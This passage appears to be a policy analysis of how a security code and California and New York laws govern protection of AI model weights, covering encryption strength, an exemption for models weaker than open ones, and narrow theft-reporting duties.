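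The code sets a minimum of 256-bit security for encryption. AES-256 meets this for stored files. X25519 key exchange provides only about 128 bits against an ordinary computer, so a lab that took the 256-bit minimum literally would need something stronger, such as ML-KEM-1024, to exchange keys between its sites.

The code's security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about four months, a lab may not have to protect a given set of weights under the code for long. This exemption is reasonable as far as capability is concerned, because thieves could download a more capable model for free, but it is less reasonable if the old weights contain fragments of users' conversations or reveal methods the lab still uses.

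California's law requires large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights and then follow them. It applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a lab may comply by promising weak protections and following them, although customers and journalists can see what it promised.

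The reporting duty is also narrow. A developer has to tell California about a theft of weights if the theft leads to death or injury, usually within 15 days of discovering the incident. A theft by an intelligence service that harmed nobody at first would not qualify under that provision. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report.

Neither state requires a specific encryption method or sets a deadline for replacing vulnerable key exchange. A lab could comply with both laws while sending its weights and its users' conversations under encryption that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer could later break.
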